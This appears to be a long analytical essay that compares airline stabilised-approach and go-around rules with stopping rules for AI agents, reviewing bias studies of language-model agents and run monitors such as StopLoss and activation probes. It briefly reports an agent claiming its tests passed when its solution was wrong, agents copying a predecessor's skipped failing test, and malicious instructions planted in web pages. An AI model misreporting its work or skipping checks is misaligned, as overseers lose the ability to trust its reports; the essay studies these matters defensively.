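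Writers still quote the 3 per cent figure, which is based on industry data from about 2011. Ross and Tomko (2021), in *Go-Around Noncompliance During Unstabilized Approaches and Landings in Commercial Aviation*, sampled 95 incident reports that US airline pilots filed between 2012 and 2016, and found that just over 63 per cent of the unstable approaches continued to a landing. The difference doesn't show that compliance has improved, because pilots choose whether to file these reports, and few would bother to report an unstable approach that ended in an ordinary landing.

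According to Blajev and Curtis, a couple of airlines said privately that their crews go around nearly every time. If that is true, the low rate elsewhere is not inevitable.

The consultancy behind the study surveyed 2,340 pilots worldwide. Pilots who described landing from an unstable approach rated the risk of the instability at 2.4 on a scale of 1 to 6, while those who described going around rated it at 4.2. Both groups were equally confident that they could fly a go-around, and both expected their company to support one. Only 46 per cent of those who landed had discussed going around. Most of them landed normally, but they tended to agree afterwards that they should not have continued.

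The ratings come from memory, and a pilot who landed safely has a reason to remember less danger. Pilots also said that the criteria were unrealistic and that they could correct their speed and descent rate as late as 500 feet. Those who had only continued unstable approaches in the previous five years agreed with their company's policy a little less than those who had only gone around (4.4 against 4.8 out of 6). Blajev and Curtis accept that pilots may call the rules unrealistic partly to justify landing.

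A business jet that overran a Tennessee runway in August 2019 was outside six of the seven limits. In Aviation Week's *Checklist*, the former astronaut Charlie Precourt says the pilot did not consider the approach unstable because he thought he could save it. The pilot tried to go around only after deploying the thrust reversers, when it was too late. All five people aboard survived.

Airline managers knew little about the problem. Only 27 per cent of the 128 surveyed would estimate the industry's compliance rate, and their average guess was 20 per cent. The average estimate for their own airlines was 34 per cent. More than a third said they did not debrief every crew that broke the policy. Many airlines also set their flight-data systems to report an approach only if it breaks two or more criteria, although breaking one requires a go-around. Pilots could reasonably conclude that management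 doesn't mind, which can lead to normalization of deviance.

### How many accidents a go-around would prevent

Blajev and Curtis cite a review of 16 years of runway excursions, in which an aircraft runs off the end or side of the runway. The review found that crews could have avoided 83 per cent of them by going around. Blajev and Curtis multiply this by the 65 per cent of accidents that happen during approach and landing, and conclude that go-arounds could prevent 54 per cent of all accidents. But the 83 per cent applies only to excursions, which made up 33 per cent of accidents from 1994 to 2010, so it supports a figure of about 27 per cent. Elsewhere they cite an analysis that found more than 80 per cent of approach and landing accidents preventable, which would support the 54 per cent figure.

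IATA found an unstable approach to be a factor in only 9 per cent of 415 accidents between 2010 and 2014. This figure is not directly comparable with estimates of how many accidents crews could have prevented by going around, because a go-around can also prevent an accident that follows a stable approach. Those estimates also depend on hindsight and don't subtract the accidents that extra go-arounds would cause.

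In the foundation's data, 52 per cent of landing excursions followed a stable approach, so no gate at 500 feet would have stopped them. Stable approaches preceded most of the excursions off the side of the runway but fewer than half of those off the end. A Boeing study, however, found that 68 per cent of overruns followed stable approaches. For excursions that follow a stable approach, Blajev and Curtis propose a later limit, which requires a go-around if the aircraft has not touched down by the end of the marked touchdown zone.

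The gates still matter. If the 4 per cent of approaches that are unstable produce 48 per cent of landing excursions, an unstable approach is about 22 times as likely as a stable one to end in an excursion. Some of that difference is probably due to the weather, since the same wind can upset an approach and push an aircraft off the runway.

### The risks of going around

Blajev and Curtis found one go-around for every 340 approaches in data from almost 500,000 flights. If every crew obeyed the gates, go-arounds would be about 14 times as common. Go-arounds are difficult partly because pilots fly them so rarely, and go-around accidents kill more people on average than approach and landing accidents. In the review of 64 go-arounds, crews delayed the decision in 39 per cent of the high-risk cases and 8 per cent of the moderate ones.

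They therefore proposed fewer compulsory go-arounds. At 1,000 feet the crew would check that the flaps and landing gear were set, and at 500 feet that the aircraft was fully stable. The crew could correct a problem at either height if they had time, but at 300 feet an unstable aircraft would have to go around. The 300-foot limit comes from a worst case in which the aircraft is sinking at 1,500 feet a minute with its engines idling. The engines may take eight seconds to respond, during which the aircraft would lose 200 feet.

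The monitoring pilot would also call out the aircraft's state at each gate on every approach, so that a missing callout would itself be a warning. Blajev and Curtis thought automatic alerts might help most. They wanted airlines to set compliance targets and follow up every unstable landing without punishing the crew. The foundation published the new gates as a proposal for airlines to try.

Lowering a limit because people ignore it looks a lot like what NASA did with the O-rings. NASA also had a calculation to support its new limit, so a supporting calculation is not much reassurance. Evidence that pilots can land safely after correcting a problem that late would be better.

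### Testing a lower gate

In the first experiment by Campbell and colleagues at the FAA and NASA, 36 airline pilots had to land simulated airliners on a wet runway whatever happened. They started from a height of 500, 300 or 100 feet, often too fast, too high or off to one side. They landed about as accurately from 300 feet as from 500. Errors at 100 feet made much more difference, shifting the touchdown point by up to about 500 feet along the runway, compared with about 100 feet for errors at 500 or 300 feet.

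Another 24 pilots were free to go around. The researchers pushed the aircraft off course below 500 feet and asked the pilots to apply a short list of criteria at 300 feet. Fourteen of the 24 found the criteria acceptable, but half would have changed the 300-foot height. Across the whole study, some pilots rated the risk of the average run at about 1 out of 20 and others at 15, so no set of criteria is likely to satisfy everyone. The final list has five criteria, covering speed, height, alignment, ground-proximity warnings and engine power.

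The pilots in the last experiment went around in 54 per cent of runs, but this is weak evidence of what pilots do on real flights. Those in the experiment had no passengers or schedule, had the criteria on a card, and soon learned to expect trouble.

The results on wind are harder to interpret because the paper reports that wind affected landings more than anything else in one experiment, but concludes that wind and visibility had little effect and that the same gates can apply in all weather. The data fit the first statement better. However, wind had a similar effect whether pilots started high or low, so a higher gate in bad weather might not have helped much.

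### Stopping rules in organisations

Managers can set limits for projects as well. In 1992 Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw compared ways of reducing commitment to a losing investment in an experiment where students made decisions for a fictional brewer. Setting minimum targets in advance, with a change of policy if the product missed them, reduced the students' commitment. So did making failure less threatening and judging the students on how they made the decision instead of how it turned out.

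In experiments on new product launches, Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997) found that many managers ignored stopping rules they had set themselves. This result and the earlier one could both be right if a target helps only when missing it has consequences, but the experiments also differed in their tasks and participants. A manager who both sets the rule and decides whether it applies is in much the same position as Hall was on Everest.

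Many companies use stage gates, which the Canadian marketing professor Robert Cooper popularised in the 1980s. They divide product development into stages, and before each one senior managers judge the project against set criteria and decide whether to release more money. The project stops unless they approve it, which is the same default as at a decision height. But Cooper has complained that in many companies the reviewers hardly ever stop anything. Airlines have the same trouble with their gates, and a formal review does not help much if everyone expects approval.

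### When a rigid limit costs too much

A limit is wasteful whenever it stops an attempt that would have succeeded. Suppose 1,000 approaches are outside an airline's limits. In 900 of them the problem is minor, and each landing has a 1 in 100,000 risk of an accident. In the other 100 the problem is serious, and the risk is 1 in 500. An accident costs $50 million. A go-around costs $2,500 in fuel and delay, and its own 1 in 100,000 risk of an accident adds an expected cost of $500.

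| What the crews do | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| All land | $10.45 million |
| 3 per cent go around, regardless of how serious the problem is | $10.2 million |
| All go around | $3 million |
| Only the 100 serious cases go around | $0.75 million |

Strict obedience leads to four times the loss of perfect judgment, but crews using their own judgment would have to break off at least 77 of the 100 serious approaches to do better than the strict rule. The survey gives little reason to expect that, since most of the pilots who landed thought the instability was manageable. In the table, a strict limit that only 3 per cent of crews obey also achieves very little. A looser limit that most crews obeyed would be much better, provided it still caught the serious cases.

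The rigid limit would cost more than it saved if the serious cases were less dangerous. With a risk of 1 in 5,000, landing every time would cost $1.45 million, less than half as much as going around every time.

Obeying a fixed limit can also do more harm than good when stopping is itself dangerous, for instance if the aircraft is on fire or nearly out of fuel. US rules let a captain break any flight rule as far as an emergency requires, but the captain may have to explain the decision in writing afterwards.

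Blajev and Curtis suggest allowing some other exceptions. An airline might require a go-around if the aircraft has not touched down within seven seconds of crossing the start of the runway, but let the crew agree on ten seconds if the runway is long and dry. The crew would have to agree before the descent and within the airline's guidelines, so that they would not be negotiating the limit during the landing.

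## Which mechanisms have counterparts in AI agents

A crew that agrees before the descent how late it may touch down has already decided when to abandon its plan. Designers of artificial agents worked on the same problem long before language models, because a program that acts in a changing world must also determine when to reconsider its plan.

### Bold and cautious agents

One family of early designs gave an agent beliefs about the world, goals it would like to reach, and intentions, which are the goals it has committed itself to pursuing. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, defined three strategies for keeping an intention:

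- A blindly committed agent keeps it until it believes it has succeeded.
- A single-minded agent also gives up when it no longer believes that success is possible.
- An open-minded agent also gives up when it no longer has the goal.

Rao and Georgeff proved that a blindly committed agent always ends up believing that it has succeeded, provided that it never holds an intention forever. Whether it has succeeded depends on whether its beliefs are true. The other strategies also rely on beliefs. The Little Rock pilots expected to land before the storm, so a single-minded agent with the same beliefs would also have continued. The Burbank captain could have gone around and still reached Burbank, so he is closer to a mixed type that Rao and Georgeff describe, which may change its ends but never reconsiders a means it has chosen.

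In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), Kinny and Georgeff tested how often an agent should reconsider its plan. Their agents moved around a simplified Tileworld, a simulated grid where holes appear and disappear, and scored by reaching holes before they disappeared. Bold agents finished their current plan before reconsidering, while cautious agents reconsidered at every opportunity. The bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because the cautious ones spent too much time thinking. The cautious agents did better when it changed fast, because the bold ones kept heading for holes that had already disappeared.

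A simple calculation gives the same pattern. Suppose that checking a plan takes as long as one step of work, and that the plan has a fixed chance of becoming useless before each step. The agent finds out only when it checks, and then switches to a good plan at once. The table shows how much of its time goes into useful work.

| Chance per step that the plan becomes useless | Checks after every step | Checks every 10 steps | Checks every 100 steps |
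|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 90% | 94% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 86% | 62% |
| 1 in 10 | 45% | 53% | 9% |

If checking used no resources, checking after every step would always be best. A language-model agent should come close to this ideal, because the model normally reads the record of its run, or a summary of it, before each action. But the model can read the record without reconsidering the plan. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) recommends explicit triggers for reconsidering, such as new evidence or a condition that no longer holds. Fan and Lan (2026), in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, reviewed about 50 modern systems and found none that combined lasting intentions with rules for reconsidering them and the authority to change method during a run.

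### Self-justification

An AI agent that keeps to a failing plan behaves like a pilot who presses on, but the cause may be quite different, and the remedy depends on the cause. Researchers can investigate the cause by running the same model again from the same point with one thing changed, which they cannot do with a pilot.

Barkett and colleagues tested o4-mini, a small OpenAI model from April 2025, for self-justification. In 2,000 of their 6,500 trials, the model did Staw's investment task. The table shows the average amount of the final $20 million, in millions, that went to the division chosen the first time.

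| | o4-mini | Staw's students |
|---|---|---|
| Own choice, bad results | $4.65 | $13.07 |
| Someone else's choice, bad results | $5.18 | $9.43 |
| Own choice, good results | $14.41 | $9.18 |
| Someone else's choice, good results | $14.19 | $8.35 |

The model moved money away from failing divisions, and slightly more so when it had made the first choice itself, which is the opposite of self-justification. However, in that condition the researchers had told the model that its job depended on sound judgment, which may have made it more careful. They also kept Staw's dates and divisions, so the model may have recognised his famous experiment.

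In another 2,000 trials, the model advised a vice-president who had made the first choice. It never supported putting more money into a failing division. Its other answers were harder to reconcile with good judgment, since it supported moving money out of a recovering division in 86 per cent of cases and out of a failing one in only 13 per cent.

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested ten models, several of them much newer, on questions they could answer by searching a small collection of invented documents. Each model first read notes on failed searches, labeled either as its own work or as a previous assistant's. The label made no detectable difference to how often the models changed direction. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next had the largest gap, 8 points, but it changed direction less often when the work was labeled a previous assistant's, the opposite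 of what self-justification would predict.

A model's information about its earlier steps comes mainly from the record, so changing the label for who did the work comes closer to changing who did it. For a person, a label would be a weak substitute for having made the decision.

### Sunk costs

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, gave OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B business cases with and without a sentence about money already spent. Across 12 versions of the test, the sentence never changed the share of answers in favour of continuing by more than 2 percentage points, compared with about 35 in people. But the cases stated that continuing had poor prospects and that stopping was cheaper, and people also escalate less when the figures are clear-cut. A less clear-cut case might have given a different result.

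Xiao and Yu tested something closer to a long task. They inserted ten invented search steps that followed a false trail into a model's record, then gave the model 12 more actions to find the answer. Control runs had either ten equally long steps about irrelevant documents or no earlier steps. Eight of nine models were less likely to switch to a productive search after the false trail than after the irrelevant steps. For seven of the eight, the drop was between 3.6 and 17.4 percentage points. The eighth, Qwen3-Next, switched in every run with no earlier steps, in 87 per cent of runs after irrelevant steps and in 23.5 per cent after the false trail.

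A sunk-cost effect would produce this pattern, but so could the names and leads that the false trail adds to the record. They point further along the trail, and a model could follow them without giving any weight to the effort already made. Qwen3-Next's switching had already fallen sharply after two steps, which fits misleading leads better than an effect that grows with effort.

*The Autonomous Sunk-Cost Fallacy* (2026) describes 13 models that built machine-learning pipelines with no human involved and very generous limits. Leading commercial models and general-purpose local ones kept experimenting after their results had levelled off, while newer models tuned for coding stopped. This behaviour doesn't establish that sunk costs were the cause. An agent told to improve a score, with plenty of budget left, may be following its instructions. A test for sunk costs would have agents reach the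 same plateau after using different amounts of their budget.

### Playing a role

Barkett and colleagues got their most dramatic result by giving the model a character to play. In 2,000 trials, it played a vice-president of finance who had championed one division for more than 20 years. That division was declining while its rival was growing. The character's stock options depended on the declining division, and he or she also faced divorce, job loss and a child's college fees. Asked to divide $50 million, the model allocated an average of 68.95 per cent to the declining division, and at least 60 per cent in 97.45 per cent of the trials.

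The researchers compared this with an even split, which isn't what an unbiased investor would choose. They didn't test the same decision without the character. In Staw's task the model had given its own failing division only 23 per cent of the money, so the character probably made a large difference, though the two tasks differ.

It is much less clear that the role produced a *bias*. The prompt asked the model to decide as a leader confronting sunk costs and concerned about reputation, so a model that acted the part well would escalate. Self-interest could also explain the choice, since someone whose stock options depend on a division has a reason to fund it. I think obedience to the role is the most likely explanation. Researchers could test this by moving the stock options to the other division, or by asking the same model to advise the company instead of playing the executive.

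The role a model is given can determine the result of an experiment. Bose tested whether receiving a favour makes a model more likely to agree to a burdensome request. The model agreed every time when one sentence described it as warm and cooperative, and refused almost every time when a sentence described it as sceptical and independent. Whether anyone had done it a favour made no difference.

A company that gives an agent such a character loses the money whatever the cause. But rewriting the prompt should fix the problem if the model is following the role, and would help much less if the model has the bias under every prompt.

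### Peers and superiors

Barkett and colleagues also had two agents discuss the second investment for three rounds, always after bad results. When one was the vice-president and the other an adviser, they escalated in 46.2 per cent of 249 trials. When they were equals who had to decide jointly, they escalated in 99.2 per cent of 251 trials. This reverses what o4-mini did alone, and it suggests that a second agent may not work as a monitoring pilot.

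The figures need checking, though. The paper lists 0.462 and 0.992 as the average shares of the money that the two groups gave to Consumer Products, and these are identical to the escalation rates. It gives the overall average as 0.487, but two groups of nearly equal size with those shares would average about 0.73, so at least one of the columns is wrong. The experiment also doesn't show why equals would escalate more. Two agents built on the same model will often make the same mistake, as two pilots reading the same faulty instrument do, but this doesn't explain the difference because it also applies to the vice-president and the adviser.

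Bose found little sign that agents give way to a majority by default. In a copy of Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, five scripted participants gave the same wrong answer to an easy question about the length of lines, and three models almost never went along with them. When the prompt named the Asch experiment, gpt-oss-120B conformed in 83.3 per cent of trials, sometimes stating the right answer before giving the wrong one. The other two models still didn't conform. The behaviour of gpt-oss-120B looked like human conformity, but its dependence on the experiment's name suggests that the model was reproducing the result expected from the experiment. Peers could still have more influence on investment decisions, which have no obvious right answer.

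### Expectation and early commitment

Expectation has the best-supported counterpart in AI agents. In one of Xiao and Yu's tests, the user said, "I believe the answer is Maren Corvane, but I'm not sure — can you check?" The suggestion was wrong, and the documents contained evidence against it. Accuracy fell by 43.5 points in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, by 42 points in GPT-5.6 Sol and by 15 to 34 points in four other models. Three of Anthropic's Claude models, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, showed no detectable effect, so language models don't necessarily have this weakness.

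The models failed at different stages. After the wrong suggestion, GPT-5.6 Luna's searches found the contrary evidence far less often. MiniMax M2.5 usually found and opened it, but still appeared to adopt the wrong answer in 45 per cent of those runs, much like the hospital residents who looked at the evidence for the right diagnosis and kept the wrong one. Telling the models to look for evidence against their leading idea raised GLM-5's accuracy by 30 points, but MiniMax M2.5 became 10.5 points less accurate even though it opened more of the contrary evidence.

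Some of this may be deference to the user instead of a distorted reading of the evidence, because the effect was smaller and less consistent when the model stated its own first guess. Trust in a colleague may similarly explain some of the results in the medical experiments. Experiments that vary the order of search results give cleaner evidence, since no user is involved. Wrong answers rose detectably in nine of ten models, by 7.6 to 66 points, when the document supporting the wrong answer came first. When the models received all the evidence in full at the start, the order made no detectable difference in nine of the ten.

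An early choice can also persist because of how an agent picks its steps. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, had a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, answer questions by moving through a network of linked facts. Some first steps looked best at the time but led away from the answer. An agent that scored each step only on how promising it looked often took these steps and rarely recovered. Keeping several routes open only delayed the failure, while simulating a few steps ahead made the agent less likely to take a misleading first step and more likely to recover if it did.

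Wang and colleagues then set the first step themselves. After a correct first step, all the methods did equally well, and after a trap, they all failed. This shows how much the first step matters, but not that agents clung to a plan they could have left, because even the agent that looked ahead failed. Poor foresight alone is enough to explain the result.

An agent's later work also comes to depend on its early choices. *DeepRewind* (2026) tracks which claims, plans and drafts depend on each commitment, so that a research agent can undo them together. Without this kind of tracking, changing course takes more work as the run goes on, so an agent may sometimes be right to continue. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) therefore uses the term "premature commitment" only for cases where settling early prevents a useful revision.

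### Drifting off course

The largest of these studies, *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), used tasks with many more steps. It tested ten models on 327 retail tasks with a library of 1,665 software tools, and an agent could see only the tools it searched for. Every task needed at least five tool calls. In some runs the researchers replaced tools with faulty or misleading ones, but always left at least one way to finish the task. GPT-5.4 solved 51.9 per cent of the tasks under normal conditions and 11.4 per cent under the harshest.

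Liu and colleagues found that failed runs usually began well. In 72.4 per cent of GPT-5.4's failures and 71.3 per cent of Gemini 3.5 Flash's, the agent made some progress, took a step that didn't help and never made progress again. Across four models, only 3.0 per cent of failed runs got back on course after such a step, and Liu and colleagues conclude that agents rarely recover.

That conclusion has the same flaw as conclusions drawn from accident statistics. The 3.0 per cent covers only failed runs, so it leaves out runs that went off course, recovered and solved the task. Counting wrong steps in all the runs would show how often agents recover.

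Other findings don't depend on this. In failed runs, the agent had already found a tool that would have moved the task forward before it made 78.0 per cent of its unhelpful calls. Most of those calls went to tools it had found recently, while the useful one was often further back in the record. This resembles a crew under stress that deals with the latest event and loses sight of the whole situation, though the agent's cause is a tendency to favour recent text rather than stress.

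Agents handled tool failures better when the feedback was clear. They never passed on a faulty tool's error message as data, but when the tool returned a plausible wrong value, they used it in a later call 42.2 per cent of the time. Pilots also cope better with an obvious failure than with a wrong reading that looks normal, as the faulty receiver on Flight 404 showed.

In the failures that Liu and colleagues classified, Gemini 3.5 Flash kept searching until the end 90.8 per cent of the time. GPT-5.4 gave up in 77.3 per cent of its failures, although it was told in the prompt that every task had a solution. *Agon* (2026), an account of an automated research system, also describes agents that drop an idea after one negative experiment. A general bias towards continuing can't explain these cases of giving up. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which concerns coding agents, treats handing a task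 over too early and persisting too long as separate failures.

### Losses, defaults and nearness to the goal

Loss framing has a weak counterpart. When Bose gave gpt-oss-120B Tversky and Kahneman's disease question, describing outcomes as deaths instead of lives saved shifted its answers by only 2 points, against about 50 in people. When the prompt named the framing experiment, the shift rose to 62 points. A real sensitivity to losses should not depend on naming the experiment, so the model was probably reproducing a textbook result. Bose tested only one model, on one version of the question and one invented equivalent, so results could differ for other models or wordings.

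Agents respond strongly to how a choice is set up. Cherep et al. (2026), in *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges*, adapted a decision task designed for people and added defaults, suggestions and highlighted information. These cues changed the models' choices far more than people's, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse. Whether continuing or stopping is the default may therefore matter more for an agent than for a pilot, though Cherep et al. did not test this.

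The goal proximity effect is hard to test in agents, as it is in pilots, because nearness to a goal and investment in it increase together. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reran a game in which players choose a type of sea animal and try to fill a net with it. People often stay with an animal they would do better to abandon. The researchers concluded that, without specialised techniques, models rarely match people in the goals they choose. The game doesn't isolate the effect of nearness, because a fuller net means both more work done and less left to do.

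A general tendency to act could make an agent persist no matter how far it is from its goal. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks and found that they were on average 21 points more accurate when they should act than when they should hold back. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) found that models kept working on unsolvable number puzzles even when told not to. Training that mostly rewards finished tasks might produce both results, but neither experiment varied the training.

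In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), small models judged their search results useless and kept searching. This is closer to Burbank than to Little Rock, because the models, like the Burbank captain, assessed the situation correctly but didn't act on the assessment. He had reasons to continue, though, with a runway in front of him and passengers to deliver. The models may lack any step that turns a judgment into a decision to stop.

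### Workload and drifting norms

Agents don't get tired, but as their records grow, the model has more to read before each step. Xiao and Yu's irrelevant searches test whether length alone makes an agent less flexible. The searches had no effect on eight models and lowered Qwen3-Next's switching by 13 points. Ten short steps are a mild test, though, since a long task may take hundreds.

*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) describes failures over longer periods, in a simulation where agents manage a company's money month by month. GPT-5.4 checked the company's position at the start, relied on the same ageing data for 27 months and then did nothing until the cash ran out. Qwen3.5-397B made an optimistic plan without checking the company's records, kept producing forecasts that supported it for 24 months and put off raising money until almost nothing was left. Overloaded crews also stop monitoring,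 but there is no evidence that these agents were overloaded. The researchers picked these two failures as illustrations, so the examples don't show how common the pattern is.

Normalization of deviance requires a way for a changed standard to persist. New NASA engineers learned the accepted standard from colleagues, but a language model usually doesn't learn permanently from a run, so each new run starts from the same standard. The standard could still drift through notes and stored memories, or through later training on the results of earlier runs. If the notes record that the last agent skipped a failing test and nothing went wrong, the next agent may skip it too. The models Xiao and Yu tested were about as likely to change direction after a previous assistant's notes as after their own, so an agent may well adopt a predecessor's habits. No study cited here has followed a standard through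 many runs. The newcomer test would be easy to apply by giving the same task to a copy of the agent without the notes and comparing what the two do.

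## Stopping rules for AI agents

Running a copy of an agent without the old notes may reveal that its plan has failed, but something still has to stop the original. Pilots use decision heights to decide when to abandon a landing. Crews seem to follow these more reliably than they follow stabilised-approach gates, and more reliably than Rob Hall followed his turnaround time on Everest. This seems to be because of a few features that an agent's limits could also have.

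### What an agent can borrow from a decision height

A pilot can tell from an instrument when the aircraft has reached decision height. Software can count an agent's steps, minutes, dollars and failed tests just as exactly, but none of these counts measures whether the plan is failing. An agent that has taken 80 steps may be stuck, or it may have a long task.

A stopping threshold for an AI agent is easy to set in advance and easier to enforce than one in a cockpit. In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) allowed each of their coding agents 100 turns, two hours and a spending limit of $9 or $26, depending on the model. When an agent reaches one of these limits, the program that runs it stops calling the model. Crews continue about 97 per cent of their unstable approaches, but an agent can't continue past a limit unless it can change the program.

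The program can also end the run by default unless somebody approves the next stage. This safeguard depends on that person checking the work, and Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, warn that people who have to confirm too many of an agent's actions start approving them without checking. Companies whose stage gates hardly ever stop a project have a similar problem.

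A pilot who abandons a landing has a safe climb procedure to follow. An agent that only searches and reads can stop safely at any point, and a coding agent usually can too if it works on a copy of the files. But an agent that stops halfway through moving a customer database may leave it in a worse state than if it had finished or never started. A task like that needs a safe way to stop, such as a tested method of restoring the old version.

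The last feature is a check by someone other than the one doing the work. A second model that did not choose the plan can watch the run, without a copilot's reluctance to challenge a captain. It should probably not share in the decisions, since two of Barkett and colleagues' agents escalated most when they had to decide jointly. It can also make the same mistake as the agent if both rely on the same misleading record.

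### Budgets, forecasts and forbidden actions

Designers can put several kinds of gate in an agent's way, and each goes wrong differently.

| Gate | What it checks | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Budget cap | Steps, time or money used so far | Ends slow runs that would have succeeded |
| Failure forecast | How likely the run is to fail | Stops good runs and misses bad ones |
| Action limit | Whether the next action is forbidden or irreversible | Lets a harmless but hopeless run continue |

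A budget cap is the agent's version of a turnaround time. It can help catch failing runs because they tend to be longer. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule based only on the number of steps a coding agent had taken. When the rule was set to stop about 5 per cent of the runs that would have succeeded, it caught 20 per cent of the failing ones, while a trained monitor caught 30 per cent. The paper also cites research showing that agents are over-optimistic when they forecast their own budgets, which is a reason for someone else to set the cap.

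An action limit is the stopping rule closest to a decision height, because it concerns the present. For example, whether a command will permanently delete a folder does not depend on how the task turns out. In one *AgentAbstain* test, the user asks the agent to copy a file and then delete everything in the working folder. The agent should copy the file but refuse to delete the folder's contents.

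Seip and colleagues enforce their limits outside the model that plans the work. Their system shows that model only the parts of the screen that fixed rules mark as trusted, and it blocks clicks and typing everywhere else. The design is meant to protect the agent from malicious instructions planted in web pages and emails, but it would suit other dangers too. If the rules omit a button the agent needs, the agent can't use it, but the omission doesn't help an attacker. The agent still completed 86 per cent of one set of tasks without a successful attack.

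### A monitor trained on finished runs

Forecasting failure is harder. StopLoss, which Liang and colleagues named after the order that sells a share once its price falls too far, works like this:

1. The researchers collect finished runs on 4,867 programming tasks, where tests decide whether the agent succeeded. They label the stretches of each failed run "abort". Those of a successful run get "continue", or "deliver" at the very end.
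2. They train five copies of a small language model to predict the label from the number of steps taken and the agent's last three actions and their results.
3. When a new agent is working, the monitor checks it after steps 5, 8, 11 and so on. Each copy gives the three possible answers raw scores a, c and d, and its failure score is e^a / (e^a + e^c + e^d), the probability it assigns to "abort". The monitor averages the five.
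4. If the average reaches a fixed threshold, the run ends.

Labelling an early part of a run by how the run ended relies on hindsight, which Dekker objects to in accident reports. It does less harm here because the training data also include successful runs. If that part looks the same in failed and successful runs, the model can learn that it predicts little.

Liang and colleagues set the threshold using the highest score that each of 90 successful runs received. The highest score matters because a single check over the threshold ends the run. They chose a threshold of 0.876, which would stop no more than 5 per cent of these runs, or four of them.

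They judged the result by the cost per retained solve:

(cost of running the agents until they stop or finish + cost of the checks) ÷ number of successful runs that the monitor left alone

Let g be the share of the running cost that stopping saves, m the cost of the checks as a share of the original running cost, and r the share of successful runs that the monitor stops by mistake. The new cost per solve, divided by the old one, is then

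(1 − g + m) / (1 − r)

The monitor therefore pays for itself only if g is greater than m + r.

The agents worked on two sets of real programming tasks, SWE-bench Verified and part of the harder SWE-bench Pro. The table shows the results for GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheap OpenAI model.

| | Verified | Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that would have succeeded | 306 | 144 |
| Of those, left alone | 303 (99.0%) | 104 (72.2%) |
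| Runs that would have failed | 119 | 69 |
| Of those, stopped | 6 (5.0%) | 30 (43.5%) |
| Change in cost per retained solve | −4.5% | −24.2% |

The monitor did almost nothing on Verified. On Pro it stopped 70 runs, 40 of which would have succeeded. The cost per solve on Pro still fell by a quarter, because that measure treats a lost success only as one fewer solve to divide the cost by and ignores the value of the solved task. On Verified, the monitor saved about $1.55 in total and lost three solved tasks, so it was worth having only if a solved task was worth less than about 50 cents. On Pro, it was worth having only if a solved task was worth less than about 1.6 times what it normally cost. Few people would use a coding agent whose work was worth so little to them, so the monitor would rarely be worth having unless the stopped tasks could be retried cheaply.

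The threshold also transferred poorly. It should have stopped about 5 per cent of successful runs, but it stopped 1 per cent on Verified and 28 per cent on Pro, although the monitor ranked runs about equally well on both. Liang and colleagues suggest that longer runs give the monitor more chances to make a mistake, and mention higher scores for successful runs on Pro as another possible cause. Higher scores probably did contribute, because run length differed little. The typical successful run took 13 steps on Verified and 16 on Pro, so the monitor checked it three times on Verified and four times on Pro, and one more check is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

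Some of the monitor's errors are easy to understand. In one run, the agent kept trying to recover a broken terminal, and the monitor stopped it with a score of 0.955, although it would have solved the task. In another, the agent reported that its own tests had passed and that it was ready to finish. Its solution was wrong, but the record showed little sign of trouble, like the Little Rock crew's early radar picture, and the score never rose above 0.550.

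Bigger models were sometimes better at spotting failure, but they cost too much to use as monitors. On the Verified tasks, monitoring Luna with GPT-5.6 Sol cost $33.20, more than the $28.44 it cost to run Luna itself, while StopLoss cost $0.44.

Liang and colleagues could get an exact count of false aborts because they let every run finish and then worked out where the monitor would have stopped it. Airlines can't do this with go-arounds, so nobody knows how many of those crews would have landed safely.

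### Why false aborts add up

In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict whether an agent's run would fail. The probes used the language model's activations, which are long lists of numbers it produces as it works. A probe checked the agent after each of the first six rounds, and the run ended if the probe's score was too high.

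Such a series of gates can stop more good runs than a single gate would. If each gate lets 98 per cent of good runs through, the share that gets through all of them depends on whether the gates would wrongly stop the same runs.

| Number of gates | Same runs each time | Mistakes independent | Different runs each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 96% | 96% |
| 6 | 98% | 89% | 88% |
| 20 | 98% | 67% | 60% |

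An airliner passes two or three gates on each approach, but an agent that works for hours could pass hundreds. Even a low false-abort rate at each gate could then end most of the runs that would have succeeded.

Ruan and colleagues therefore set a target for global recall, the share of good runs that survive every gate. They first limited how many good runs each gate could stop, using an estimate that allowed for bad luck in a small sample. Then they tried all 46,656 combinations of six such limits on a separate set of tasks. They kept the combination that saved the most computing while exceeding the target by at least 2 percentage points. If no combination qualified, the system stopped no runs.

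With a target of 90 per cent, the system saved between 24.7 and 60.2 per cent of the text the agents would have generated, across two environments and three small models. The best case was a crafting game played by a small model, where raising the target to 97 per cent cut the savings to 31.6 per cent. One well-placed gate saved 40.1 per cent at the 90 per cent target, while six equally strict gates saved only 8.3 per cent, so the savings depended heavily on where the system took its risks.

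The probes did better than a monitor that used only the agent's behaviour. The gap was widest in the shopping task, where the probes saved about 42 per cent at a 95 per cent target, compared with 10 per cent for the monitor. But probes need access to the model's activations, which companies that sell a model as an online service generally don't provide.

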